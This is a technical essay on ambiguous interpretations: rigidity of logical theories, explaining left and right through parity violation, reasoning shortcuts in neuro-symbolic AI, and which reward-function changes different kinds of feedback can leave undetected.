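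For example, "number" can be read as "square number" in the theory of multiplication on the positive whole numbers. Every theorem is still a theorem, since the squares multiply just as the numbers do, with the squares of primes as the new primes. But the new reading is only a copy of the original, because the formula y = x × x matches each number with its square. Engler and Zayton treat two readings as the same if a formula in the theory's language defines such a match, called a definable isomorphism. They call a theory *rigid* if all its self-interpretations are the same as the original reading in this sense, which means that its axioms allow no different reading of its theorems.

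The main results are as follows, assuming that the theories are consistent.

| Theory | Subject | Rigid? |
|---|---|---|
| Successor arithmetic | Counting up by one | Yes for single numbers, no for pairs |
| Presburger arithmetic | Addition of natural numbers | Yes |
| Skolem arithmetic | Multiplication of positive whole numbers | Yes for single numbers, no for pairs |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | The usual axioms for plus and times | No |
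| True arithmetic | Every true first-order sentence about plus and times | Yes |
| Real closed fields | Algebra and order of the real numbers | Yes |
| Algebraically closed fields | Algebra of the complex numbers and similar fields | Yes |
| ZF | The usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice | No |
| ZFC | ZF with the axiom of choice | No, and neither is any consistent extension in the same language |

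Pakhomov and Zapryagaev (2020) proved the result for Presburger arithmetic. A simple construction by Engler and Zayton shows that successor arithmetic fails. They build a second reading from pairs of ordinary numbers whose first member is 0, 1 or 2. The pairs (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), … form an ordinary counting sequence. The pairs beginning with 1 run in the opposite direction, from … (1, 2), (1, 1) down to (1, 0), and then continue with (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), …. Together these form the natural numbers plus an extra chain that is endless in both directions, which is the kind of unintended model that makes "even" undefinable.

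Peano arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many self-interpretations that differ in which sentences they turn into theorems. For some sentences O, one reading of "number", "plus" and "times" turns O into a theorem and another turns its negation into one. However, PA is rigid if we count only readings that can be undone. If a further translation, applied before or after a reading, restores the original up to definable isomorphism, then the reading was already the same as the original. ZF also has this weaker property. True arithmetic, which includes all the true sentences that PA leaves undecided, is rigid even if we count all readings.

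No additional sentences can make ZFC fix the meaning of its own terms. Engler and Zayton use a construction by Kanovei and Shelah to define, within the theory, a copy of the universe of sets that has extra "finite" numbers. Every sentence of set theory has the same truth value in the copy as in the original, so no axiom in that language can exclude the copy. Yet for each formula, the theory proves that the formula does not match the copy with the original. Whether ZF has a consistent rigid extension in its own language is still open, but any such extension would have to refute the axiom of choice.

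### The two square roots of −1

A theory can be rigid even though its models have many automorphisms. The theory of algebraically closed fields is rigid, but all its models have automorphisms that move some elements. In the complex numbers, conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi and preserves all sums and products. The usual language of fields has no symbol for i, so conjugation moves numbers without changing the meaning of "plus", "times" or any other symbol, and it doesn't give the theory a new reading.

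Suppose we add a constant i, with the axiom i × i = −1, to the theory of algebraically closed fields in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0. We can then translate i as −i and leave everything else unchanged. Since −i also squares to −1, any model is still a model after this exchange. Every theorem therefore translates into a theorem, which makes the exchange a self-interpretation.

It would count as the original reading only if some formula defined an automorphism that sends i to −i. Engler and Zayton do not discuss this case, but their proof for fields rules out such a formula. The numbers fixed by a definable automorphism form a definable set, and in these fields a definable set is either finite or contains all but finitely many numbers. This set contains every fraction, so it is infinite and can leave out only finitely many numbers. But if the automorphism moved some number z, it would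 also move z + 1, z + 2 and so on, and the set would leave out infinitely many. A definable automorphism therefore moves nothing, and the theory with a name for i is not rigid.

The theory does prove that i and −i are different, because they add up to zero but neither gives zero when added to itself. Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, call two objects weakly discernible if there is a relation that each has to the other but neither has to itself. Comparisons of switches distinguish 0 from 1 in this way, establishing that there are two values but not which is which.

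Even a rigid theory can have this ambiguity. If we also add a symbol for "is a real number", conjugation becomes definable, because every complex number is a + bi for some real a and b. The reading that exchanges i and −i now counts as the same as the original, and the rigidity of the theory of the real numbers carries over to the complete theory of the complex numbers with both symbols. But the exchange still preserves every theorem. If someone had decided that multiplying by i means turning anticlockwise, a reader couldn't work out from the axioms which way to turn. Engler and Zayton's results on groups include a case even closer to the switches. In a group with two elements, 0 and a, "zero" can refer to a, and this reading counts as unchanged because the formula y = x + a defines the exchange. Rigidity rules out only readings that the theory's own formulas can't match with the original,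 so it isn't enough for a designer who cares which of two matching readings a system has.

### Explaining left and right

Clockwise and anticlockwise, like left and right, are mirror images. Immanuel Kant pointed out in 1768 that a left hand and a right hand can agree in all their internal distances and angles. In the 1960s, Martin Gardner popularised the problem of explaining "left" by radio to a distant civilisation without referring to any object that both sides can see. We can't send a picture row by row, because the recipients would need to know which side each row starts on. A reflection preserves all distances and angles but exchanges left and right, so by Padoa's method no description using only distances and angles can define "left".

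Until the mid-1950s, physicists generally believed that the laws of nature were mirror-symmetric too. If they were, describing an experiment would not have helped either. In 1956, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang questioned whether the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay, had this symmetry. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tested this with cobalt-60 and published the result in 1957. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field and counted the electrons the nuclei emitted. More electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it.

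Suppose nuclei spinning about a vertical axis emit most of their electrons downward, and an upright mirror stands beside them. In the mirror, the nuclei spin the other way but still emit most of their electrons downward. Real nuclei that spin the other way emit most of them upward, so the process in the mirror never happens. We can therefore define the left hand in a message as the one whose thumb points the way most of the electrons go when its fingers curl in the direction the nuclei spin.

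The definition works only if the recipients understand "cobalt", "electron" and "spin" and can do the experiment, and Putnam could permute those words too. The cobalt experiment also doesn't exclude a relabelling that swaps both left with right and matter with antimatter. The preference is reversed for antimatter, so a civilisation made of antimatter would follow the instructions and choose the right hand. In 1964, an experiment with neutral kaons found a small effect that changes under this combined swap, so the message could use it to specify which kind of matter it means.

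### One situation or two

If the laws of physics were mirror-symmetric, reflecting the entire universe would probably make no real difference. Physicists often think the same about any models related by a symmetry. The equations of general relativity still hold if one permutes the points of spacetime smoothly, and Caulton and Butterfield (2010), in *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism*, agree with the consensus that the original and permuted models represent the same state of affairs. On the structuralist view they describe, only qualitative properties and relations distinguish points from one another, so there is no further fact about which point is which. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, hold more cautiously that a symmetry doesn't by itself show that two models represent the same world, and only gives physicists a reason to look for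 a clear account of reality on which they do.

With goals, the two readings usually describe different things, because the words in a specification also apply to objects outside it. Suppose a surgical robot learns "left" only from reports of whether two marks are on the same side of a body. A reading that swaps left and right also fits every report, but a robot with that reading will remove a patient's healthy kidney when a surgeon tells it to remove the diseased left one.

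## Symmetric rules and wrongly learned concepts

Some AI systems learn concepts much as the surgical robot learned "left", from rules about the concepts rather than examples of them. In these *neuro-symbolic* systems, a neural network assigns a value to each concept on a list based on an input, such as a picture from a car's camera. A program then applies rules about those concepts to produce an answer. Training usually checks only whether the answer is correct, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. The network can therefore learn any interpretation of the pictures that leads to correct answers under the rules.

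*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a simplified driving task. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light. Swapping the two sides of an "or" doesn't change the result, so the car still makes the right decision every time. Even a training set with every combination of pedestrians and lights would not reveal the mistake.

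Exchanging the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" is an automorphism of the rule, and the exchanged reading is a reasoning shortcut. Some shortcuts do not come from relabelling concepts. For example, the network could report a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, and never report a pedestrian. This merges the two concepts, and no relabelling can separate them.

Both mistakes become apparent when the rules change. Suppose someone installs the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency and has to stop only for pedestrians.

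| Scene during an emergency | Correct concepts | Concepts exchanged | "Red light" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

If the concepts are exchanged, the ambulance waits at a red light when the crossing is empty and drives at a pedestrian when there is no red light. If they are merged, it never stops in an emergency.

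As long as the original rule applies, neither mistake affects the car's decisions, and Marconato and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts are harmless if people only want correct decisions. But people also use the concepts for other purposes. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light. An engineer might also use the network's concept of a pedestrian in a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians, and that proof would not be about actual pedestrians.

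The number of shortcuts depends on the network as well as the rule. If the network can treat each combination of concepts separately, it can map each combination to any combination with the same answer. When M combinations share an answer, there are M^M ways to do this. Three combinations of pedestrian and red light lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so 3³ × 1 = 27 mappings always give the right decision. One is the intended mapping, one exchanges the two concepts, and the other 25 do not come from relabelling the concepts.

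Marconato and colleagues do the same count for a task like the one with two switches, where the label records whether two bits differ. Sixteen mappings (2² × 2²) always give the right label. If the network has to read each bit separately, only the intended mapping and the reversed one remain. This restriction removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts and leaves the one that comes from a symmetry.

### Two small examples

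Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study when a set of rules allows only the intended mapping. They treat the rules as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which, as in sudoku, the goal is to find values that meet a list of conditions. The unknowns are the concepts that a mapping φ assigns to the network's outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on. Each output stands for one kind of input, such as handwritten 2s. The *solution set* contains every mapping that satisfies the rules. The *shortcut count* is the number of solutions minus one, because the intended mapping is always a solution. Most of their results are about one-to-one mappings, in which each output has a different concept and every concept is used.

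In their opening example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and there are two rules:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

If we list the values for n₀ to n₃ in order, the intended mapping is (0, 1, 2, 3). The digits make a sum of 3 in two ways, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Either pair can go with either rule, and the two digits in each pair can be in either order. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 solutions out of the 24 one-to-one mappings:

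(0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1, 0),
(1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 0, 1).

The shortcut count is therefore 7.

A relabelling of the four digits is an automorphism of this solution set, meaning that it preserves the set, if it keeps 0 paired with 3 and 1 paired with 2. It can swap 0 with 3, swap 1 with 2, exchange the two pairs, or combine these. There are eight such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. For example, exchanging 0 with 1 and 3 with 2 turns (0, 1, 2, 3) into (1, 0, 3, 2).

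The other example has three outputs and the concepts 0, 1 and 2, arranged like the hours on a three-hour clock. Each output must come one hour after the one before:

φ(n₁) ≡ φ(n₀) + 1 and φ(n₂) ≡ φ(n₁) + 1 (mod 3).

The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy both rules. The automorphisms are the three rotations of the clock, including the identity.

No swap of two concepts works here. Swapping 0 and 1 turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 0, 2), and 0 doesn't come one hour after 1. Any other swap also makes the digits run backwards around the clock. Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules *discriminative* if swapping two concepts never turns one solution into another. Rules with a single one-to-one solution must be discriminative, because swapping two concepts in that solution gives a different mapping, which can't also be a solution. But being discriminative isn't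 enough to rule out shortcuts. The clock's rules are discriminative and still allow two, so a designer who tested only swaps of two concepts would wrongly conclude that the rules were safe.

The eight solutions for the four digits form a single orbit, although Takemura and colleagues contrast them with the clock's solutions, which they describe as a single orbit. They base the contrast on the four digits having two unconnected sets of outputs that can each be rearranged. But the relabelling that turns any one of the eight solutions into another keeps 0 paired with 3 and 1 with 2, so it is one of the eight automorphisms.

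On the clock, knowing that n₀ is 0 determines the other two outputs, so one pin is enough. With the four digits, the same fact determines only n₃. The values of n₁ and n₂ can still be swapped, so a second pin is needed.

### Several solutions without a symmetry

If the automorphism group is trivial, meaning that its only member is the relabelling that changes nothing, no automorphism relates two different solutions. Takemura and colleagues warn that there may still be more than one solution. For example, adding the rule "n₀ is not 2" to the clock excludes (2, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). Rotating by one hour turns the first into the second, but it also turns the second into the excluded mapping, so it is no longer an automorphism. Rotating by two hours fails for the same reason. The rules now have no symmetry and are discriminative, but they still allow a shortcut.

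A shortcut needs only one solution that differs from the intended one, so a set of rules can allow a shortcut even if no automorphism works for every solution at once. Finding a symmetry can therefore prove that the rules are ambiguous, but finding none can't prove that they are unambiguous. This is consistent with Svenonius's test, which uses the symmetries of a finite structure to determine what its formulas can define, because the test applies to a single complete structure, while the rules of the clock leave open which of two structures the designer meant.

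Takemura and colleagues do not have a general condition that guarantees a single solution. Rules that link all the outputs together are not enough, since the clock's rules do this and still allow more than one solution. Such links are not necessary either. In MNIST-Half, a task with handwritten digits from 0 to 4, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. No sum connects 0 and 1 with the other digits, yet only a single one-to-one mapping satisfies all four sums.

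That result depends on the one-to-one assumption. The first two sums determine how the network reads 0 and 1. If it reads a 2 as t, it must read a 3 as 5 − t and a 4 as 6 − t, which is possible for t = 2, 3 or 4. With t = 3, it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3. With t = 4, it reads them as 4, 1 and 2, so it reads both 1 and 3 as 1. Both are valid shortcuts for a network that can read two different digits as the same one, and training on sums alone doesn't prevent this. A designer who relies on the assumption has to build it into the network.

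### Checking the rules before training

A designer can check a set of rules for shortcuts without training anything. Takemura and colleagues translate the rules into answer set programming, a language in which a solver searches for everything that meets stated conditions. They first check that the intended mapping satisfies the rules, then forbid that mapping and have the solver search for another. If the solver proves none exists, the rules allow no shortcuts. Otherwise it returns the shortcuts, and the designer can add labels or pins to exclude them.

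They tried this on eight tasks from rsbench, a public benchmark suite, and set the solver to stop after 10,000 mappings. The four MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA are about driving, and CLE4EVR and Kandinsky are about the shapes, colours and other properties of objects.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
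| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |

The only shortcut in MNIST-XOR swaps 0 and 1, as with the two switches. For the last four tasks, the researchers replaced the full training data with two to eight artificial examples per task, written to represent the rules, and they cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. Adding examples can only remove solutions, so a count of zero shortcuts would have been conclusive, but the large counts might shrink with the full data. These counts show that a few examples leave many shortcuts possible, but they are weaker evidence of how many a real training set would allow.

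Every search took about half a second or less, but checking may not always be this fast. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed shortcut satisfies the rules, but proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of mappings, and no known method avoids this in all cases.

The proof turns any logical formula into a set of rules. Each variable in the formula gets two outputs and two concepts, "true" and "false", and the order in which the outputs take the concepts represents the variable's truth value. The rules always allow the intended mapping, which represents "every variable is true". They allow any other mapping only if its truth values satisfy the formula. The formula includes an extra variable that has to be false, so the intended mapping never satisfies it. A shortcut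 exists exactly when some truth values satisfy the formula, so a fast method for certifying rules could also quickly prove that formulas can't be satisfied. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The number of shortcuts equals the number of ways to satisfy the formula, so counting shortcuts is at least as hard as counting those ways.

The half-second searches do not test this difficulty much. With 21 outputs there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ one-to-one mappings, but finding 10,000 solutions is easy when solutions are plentiful. Proving that there are none is hard, and the solver did that only for MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, which have five and four outputs respectively.

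### Concepts of different types

Takemura and colleagues define automorphisms that apply one relabelling of one list of concepts to all outputs. This suits digits, since every output takes its value from the same list. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that it doesn't suit the last four tasks in the table. A colour and a shape do not share a list of values. The driving tasks have 20 independent yes-or-no detectors (the rules determine the 21st from the others), and 20 detectors can't each have a different value with only two values available.

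Xu works through CLE4EVR, where each scene contains two objects. In the public version, objects come in two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, and the rule accepts a scene if its objects match in colour, shape and material. Xu calls a reading of a scene a solution if the rule accepts it. Ignoring size, there are 144 possible readings, and 12 of them are solutions. A network that misreads an accepted scene as any of the other 11 solutions still gives the right answer.

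To measure how much of this ambiguity comes from symmetry, Xu then computes the share of *unexplained* pairs, which are pairs of solutions that no automorphism relates. If the share is 0%, all solutions are in one orbit, so each of the 11 wrong readings is a relabelled version of the right one. That doesn't make the rules safe, because they still allow the wrong readings.

To apply a single relabelling to CLE4EVR, we need its attributes to share one list of values, and the most direct way to get this is padding. We number each attribute's values in the order the configuration file lists them, then add a dummy third colour and a dummy third material so that every attribute has values 0, 1 and 2. A relabelling can't turn a real colour into the dummy, so it must leave 2 unchanged. The only relabelling that changes anything swaps 0 and 1, which simultaneously swaps red with blue, rubber with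 metal and cube with star, and leaves the toroid unchanged. It groups the 12 solutions into 6 pairs, so it leaves 60 of the 66 possible pairs of solutions (90.91%) unexplained.

This figure comes from the padding. The rule treats all three shapes alike, but the padded relabelling leaves the toroid fixed because it is last in the file. If the file listed the star last, the star would stay fixed instead.

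Xu replaces the single relabelling with a *componentwise* one, in which each attribute of each object has its own relabelling of its values. The rule determines which relabellings must agree. The two colours must match, so both objects need the same relabelling of colours, and likewise for shapes and materials. That leaves 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 automorphisms. They can turn any solution into any other, so the unexplained share is 0%.

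Takemura and colleagues must have put CLE4EVR's attributes into a single list, but they do not say how, so nobody can reproduce their shortcut count of 5,759 from the public configuration. Xu does not say that their counts are wrong.

Componentwise relabelling uses separate relabellings for the two objects, but one could also reasonably apply a single relabelling of each attribute type to both. The two choices give the same 24 automorphisms for colour, shape and material, but they differ once we include size, which the rule ignores. A shared relabelling of sizes can never turn two objects of equal size into objects of unequal size, and 44.86% of pairs become unexplained, while the figure is still 0% with separate relabellings. Xu bases the choice on the design of the system. If one network processes both objects, a systematic mistake about sizes affects both in the same way, whereas two separate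 networks can make different mistakes.

The possible relabellings also depend on whether we consider one sum or all of them. If two handwritten digits add up to 9, there are ten possible readings, and componentwise relabelling puts them all in one orbit. A relabelling that works for every sum would have to raise one digit by some amount k and lower the other by k, and because digits run only from 0 to 9, k must be 0. So a network that gets the sum right for every pair of digits can't be relabelling the digits consistently, although it could still misread individual pairs. A consistent relabelling can still be possible when training covers only a few sums. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a network could satisfy both by reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6.

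### Yes-or-no concepts

When every concept is a single bit, the only way to relabel a value is to flip it. A componentwise relabelling is then a choice of which bits to flip, and Xu can say exactly when automorphisms account for all the solutions. Flipping at least one bit changes every combination of bits, so an automorphism other than "flip nothing" never leaves a solution where it was. Each orbit therefore has exactly as many members as there are automorphisms. With g automorphisms and s solutions, the unexplained share is

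1 − (g − 1)/(s − 1),

which is zero exactly when g = s.

This happens when the solution set is an *affine coset*, which is the set we get by applying every flip pattern in a group to one combination of bits. For example, the rule "an odd number of the three bits are 1" has the solutions 100, 010, 001 and 111. We can reach all four from 100 by flipping either nothing or any two bits. These four flip patterns form a group because applying one after another always has the same effect as one of the four. For instance, flipping bits 1 and 2 and then bits 2 and 3 is the same as flipping bits 1 and 3. All four patterns preserve the rule, so g = s = 4 and nothing is unexplained.

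In general, if automorphisms connect all the solutions, then applying them to any one solution produces the whole set. Automorphisms form a group, so the set is an affine coset. Conversely, if the set is an affine coset, the flip patterns that build it turn solutions into solutions, and any two solutions differ by one of these patterns, so automorphisms connect all the solutions. Sets of this kind are the solution sets of rules about whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, such as "the two switches differ."

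For the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", the combinations that lead to "stop" do not form an affine coset. With the pedestrian bit first, they are 10, 01 and 11. That makes three, and the number of members in an affine coset is always a power of two. The only flip pattern that preserves the set is "flip nothing", so all pairs are unexplained. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights is a symmetry of the rule, but Xu's measure misses it because the exchange swaps the two detectors without relabelling their "yes" and "no" values.

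The full rules for the driving tasks give a similar result. With 20 detectors, 812,250 combinations lead to the answer "stop, and do not turn left or right". The only flip that preserves this set is that of the detector "follow". The rules mention "follow" as one reason to drive on, but it never affects the outcome, because whenever there is no reason to stop, the road is clear and the car may drive on anyway. With two automorphisms and 812,250 solutions, the formula gives an unexplained share of 99.9999%. The readings "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" are both solutions, and Xu notes that they are in different orbits, since they differ in two bits that no automorphism flips. When Xu excludes impossible scenes, such as a red and a green light together, the unexplained share is still at least 96.97% for every answer the car can give.

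Xu also proves that in rules that use only "and" and "or", without "not", the only detectors one can flip without changing any answer are those that never matter. Suppose that flipping some group of detectors never changes the answer. Flipping takes the group from all off to all on, so the answer is the same at both extremes. Turning more detectors on can only move the answer towards "stop", so the answer must also be the same for every setting in between. A detector that reports the opposite of what it should, like the reversed mapping φ′, therefore can't go unnoticed under the stop rule if training covers every combination, although two exchanged detectors can. Even for rules this simple, deciding whether any flip preserves all the answers is coNP-complete.

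### How much symmetry explains

Xu measured eleven families of rules, and the share of unexplained pairs ranged from 0% to 99.9999%.

| Rule | Solutions | Unexplained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits with a given sum | 2 to 10 | 0% |
| Two objects match in colour, shape and material (CLE4EVR) | 12 | 0% |
| Each row and column of a 3 × 3 grid contains three symbols once | 12 | 54.55% |
| Two digits whose product is 0 | 19 | 57.89% |
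| Two of three objects match (Kandinsky) | 162 | 81.99% |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 288 | 91.99% |
| Random logical formulas (36 of them) | varies | 94.55% on average |
| Driving, "stop and do not turn" | 812,250 | 99.9999% |

Xu predicted from the structure of the rules that those joined by "and" would produce only symmetric ambiguity, while those with "or" would produce other kinds. Of 15 predictions, 13 were correct. All 15 appear in the same released code that tests them, which has no independent timestamp, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. Both incorrect predictions were for rules with "or" that had 0% unexplained pairs. One of these rules accepts a scene if one object is a large cube and the other a large cylinder, in either order. Swapping "cube" and "cylinder" turns each of the two alternatives into the other, so they belong to the same orbit.

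Rules with only "and" can fail too. Suppose that a, b and c each have one of three colours, and the rules are "a differs from b" and "a differs from c". There are 12 solutions. Under each rule, the two items it mentions must have their colours relabelled in the same way, so all three items share one relabelling. A shared relabelling can't turn a solution in which b and c match into one in which they differ, so the solutions form two orbits of six.

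A single special value can break the symmetry, as 0 does in the product of two digits. For every nonzero product that more than one pair of digits can produce, all the solutions are in one orbit. For a product of 0, each place holds 0 in ten of the 19 solutions and each other digit only once. An automorphism can't change how often a value appears in a given place, so it can't turn a 0 in either place into another digit. The solutions therefore split into three orbits: the pair (0, 0), the nine pairs with 0 only in first place, and the nine with 0 only in second place. When Xu trained standard networks on sums and products, all the networks' wrong readings that still gave the right answer were for products of 0.

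The grid puzzles have too few automorphisms for any orbit to contain all 12 solutions. Cells in the same row or column must differ, which forces every cell to have the same relabelling, and three symbols have only six relabellings.

Kandinsky's rule fails because of the objects' positions. It accepts a picture of three objects if two of them match in both shape and colour and the third has a different shape. When objects 1 and 2 match, object 3 can have any of the three colours, and an automorphism must preserve this freedom. But when object 3 belongs to the matching pair, it must share the colour of object 1 or object 2, which leaves it at most two of the three colours. No automorphism can therefore change which pair matches. If we also allow relabellings that exchange the objects, which Xu considers appropriate when a network treats them as interchangeable, the six orbits merge into two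 and the unexplained share falls from 81.99% to 44.72%.

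## Reward functions that no amount of data can separate

A program can list every reading of a small set of rules because there are finitely many. But a reward function assigns a real number to every possible step, so if the data don't fully determine it, infinitely many candidates usually remain. Skalse and colleagues describe these candidates by the changes to a reward function that would leave the data the same. They do this for most common kinds of feedback, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

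### When a later use tolerates the ambiguity

If two reward functions would produce the same data from a given source, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use of the learned reward exactly when any two such functions lead to the same result, such as the same policy. In the earlier notation, f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply u(R₁) = u(R₂).

For the two items A and B, the values (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are in the same group because both add up to 2. This ambiguity doesn't matter when choosing between both items and neither, since that choice depends only on the total. It does matter when choosing just one item, because A is better under the first pair of values and B is better under the second.

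The same test compares two data sources. If every group of the first lies inside a group of the second, the first is at least as informative, however the designer uses the result. Sometimes neither source passes the test against the other, and then using both leaves fewer candidates than using either alone.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can add certain rewards to any task without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each state s, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

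γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stay at B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Stay at A | 0 |

An agent that goes from A to B and back gains 9 and loses 10 one step later, which adds 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 to its return. If it goes to B and stays there forever, it gains 9 and then loses 1 at every later step. The discounted losses sum to 9, so this also adds 0.

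The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an n-step path from s₀ to sₙ. The first term approaches 0 as the path gets longer, so every endless path from A adds 0 and every endless path from B adds −10. Since the agent doesn't choose where it starts, these additions never favour one policy over another. Someone who read the shaped rewards without knowing this might well conclude that the designer wanted the agent to go to B.

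### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each outcome gives the same average as 11 for x and −9 for y. Skalse and colleagues call a change an *S′-redistribution* (S′ is the next state) if it preserves the average reward of every action in every state.

The table shows which changes each source can't detect. It leaves out rewards for impossible steps, which none of these sources reveals, and rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach, which whole trajectories don't reveal.

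| Data source | Changes that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least multiplying by a positive number; at most any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
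| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same changes as for lotteries; the full extent is unknown |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. The probability of an action in a state is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and then acting optimally. With β = 1, an action with a Q of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a Q of 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions. Potential shaping lowers Q for every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same. Redistribution does not affect Q. Another common model of demonstrators, maximum causal entropy,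 adds a bonus for random behaviour, and exactly the same changes to the reward function leave the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged.

Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward function. To build another reward function with the same optimal policies, we can choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state s. We then set the rewards so that the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals Ψ(s) for each optimal action and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. For example, if three actions end the episode with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, changing the rewards to 3, −50 and 2.9 leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

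Even this assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so that an observer can treat an action that never occurs as suboptimal. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

In a noisy comparison, a person chooses between two stretches of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂, and prefers the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

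A *fragment* is a stretch of a trajectory of any finite length, including zero. To find the reward for a step, one can repeatedly ask a person whether they prefer that step to the zero-length fragment. If they say yes with probability p, the reward is (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1, a step preferred 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. Comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward for every step if the learner knows β. If it doesn't, they determine the rewards only up to a common positive factor.

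Noiseless comparisons are less informative than noisy ones. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. A person who never makes a mistake prefers 3 to 1 and 1 to 0, but would give the same answers if the top prize were 1.5. The gamble averages 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the optimal choice changes from the gamble to the safe reward. With noise and β = 1, the person would choose the top prize over the safe reward about 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, and this difference would distinguish the two cases. Asking the person once to choose between the safe reward and the gamble would also distinguish them.

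Noise helps only because we assume it takes a particular form. Skalse and colleagues point out that other kinds of noise may not reveal the sizes of the rewards. If people chose the better option 80% of the time regardless of how much better it was, their mistakes would not help determine the size of the top prize.

If the environment doesn't change, most of these sources are enough to compute an optimal policy, with noiseless comparisons the main exception. But training often stops short of the optimum, so it also matters how the reward function ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and a positive factor. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore reveals the complete ranking,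 but optimal demonstrators generally do not, except in an environment with one state and two actions. In the example with three actions, the first action is optimal both under rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and under rewards of 3, −50 and 2.9, but an agent that never learned to carry it out would choose the second action in the first case and the third in the other.

### Which classes come from a group

Shaping with one potential and then another is the same as shaping with their sum, and shaping with −Φ undoes shaping with Φ, so the potential-shaping changes form a group. Redistributions also form a group, since each one adds rewards that average zero for every action. These groups depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the reward function. The reward functions consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy therefore form a single orbit, and the same holds for noisy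 comparisons of whole trajectories. For lotteries, the group also includes multiplication by positive numbers.

Which changes to a reward function leave its optimal policies the same depends on the reward function itself. If two actions end the episode with rewards of 5 and 0, adding 2 to the second reward leaves the first action optimal. If the rewards were 1 and 0, the same addition would make the second action optimal, so the permitted additions differ between the two reward functions.

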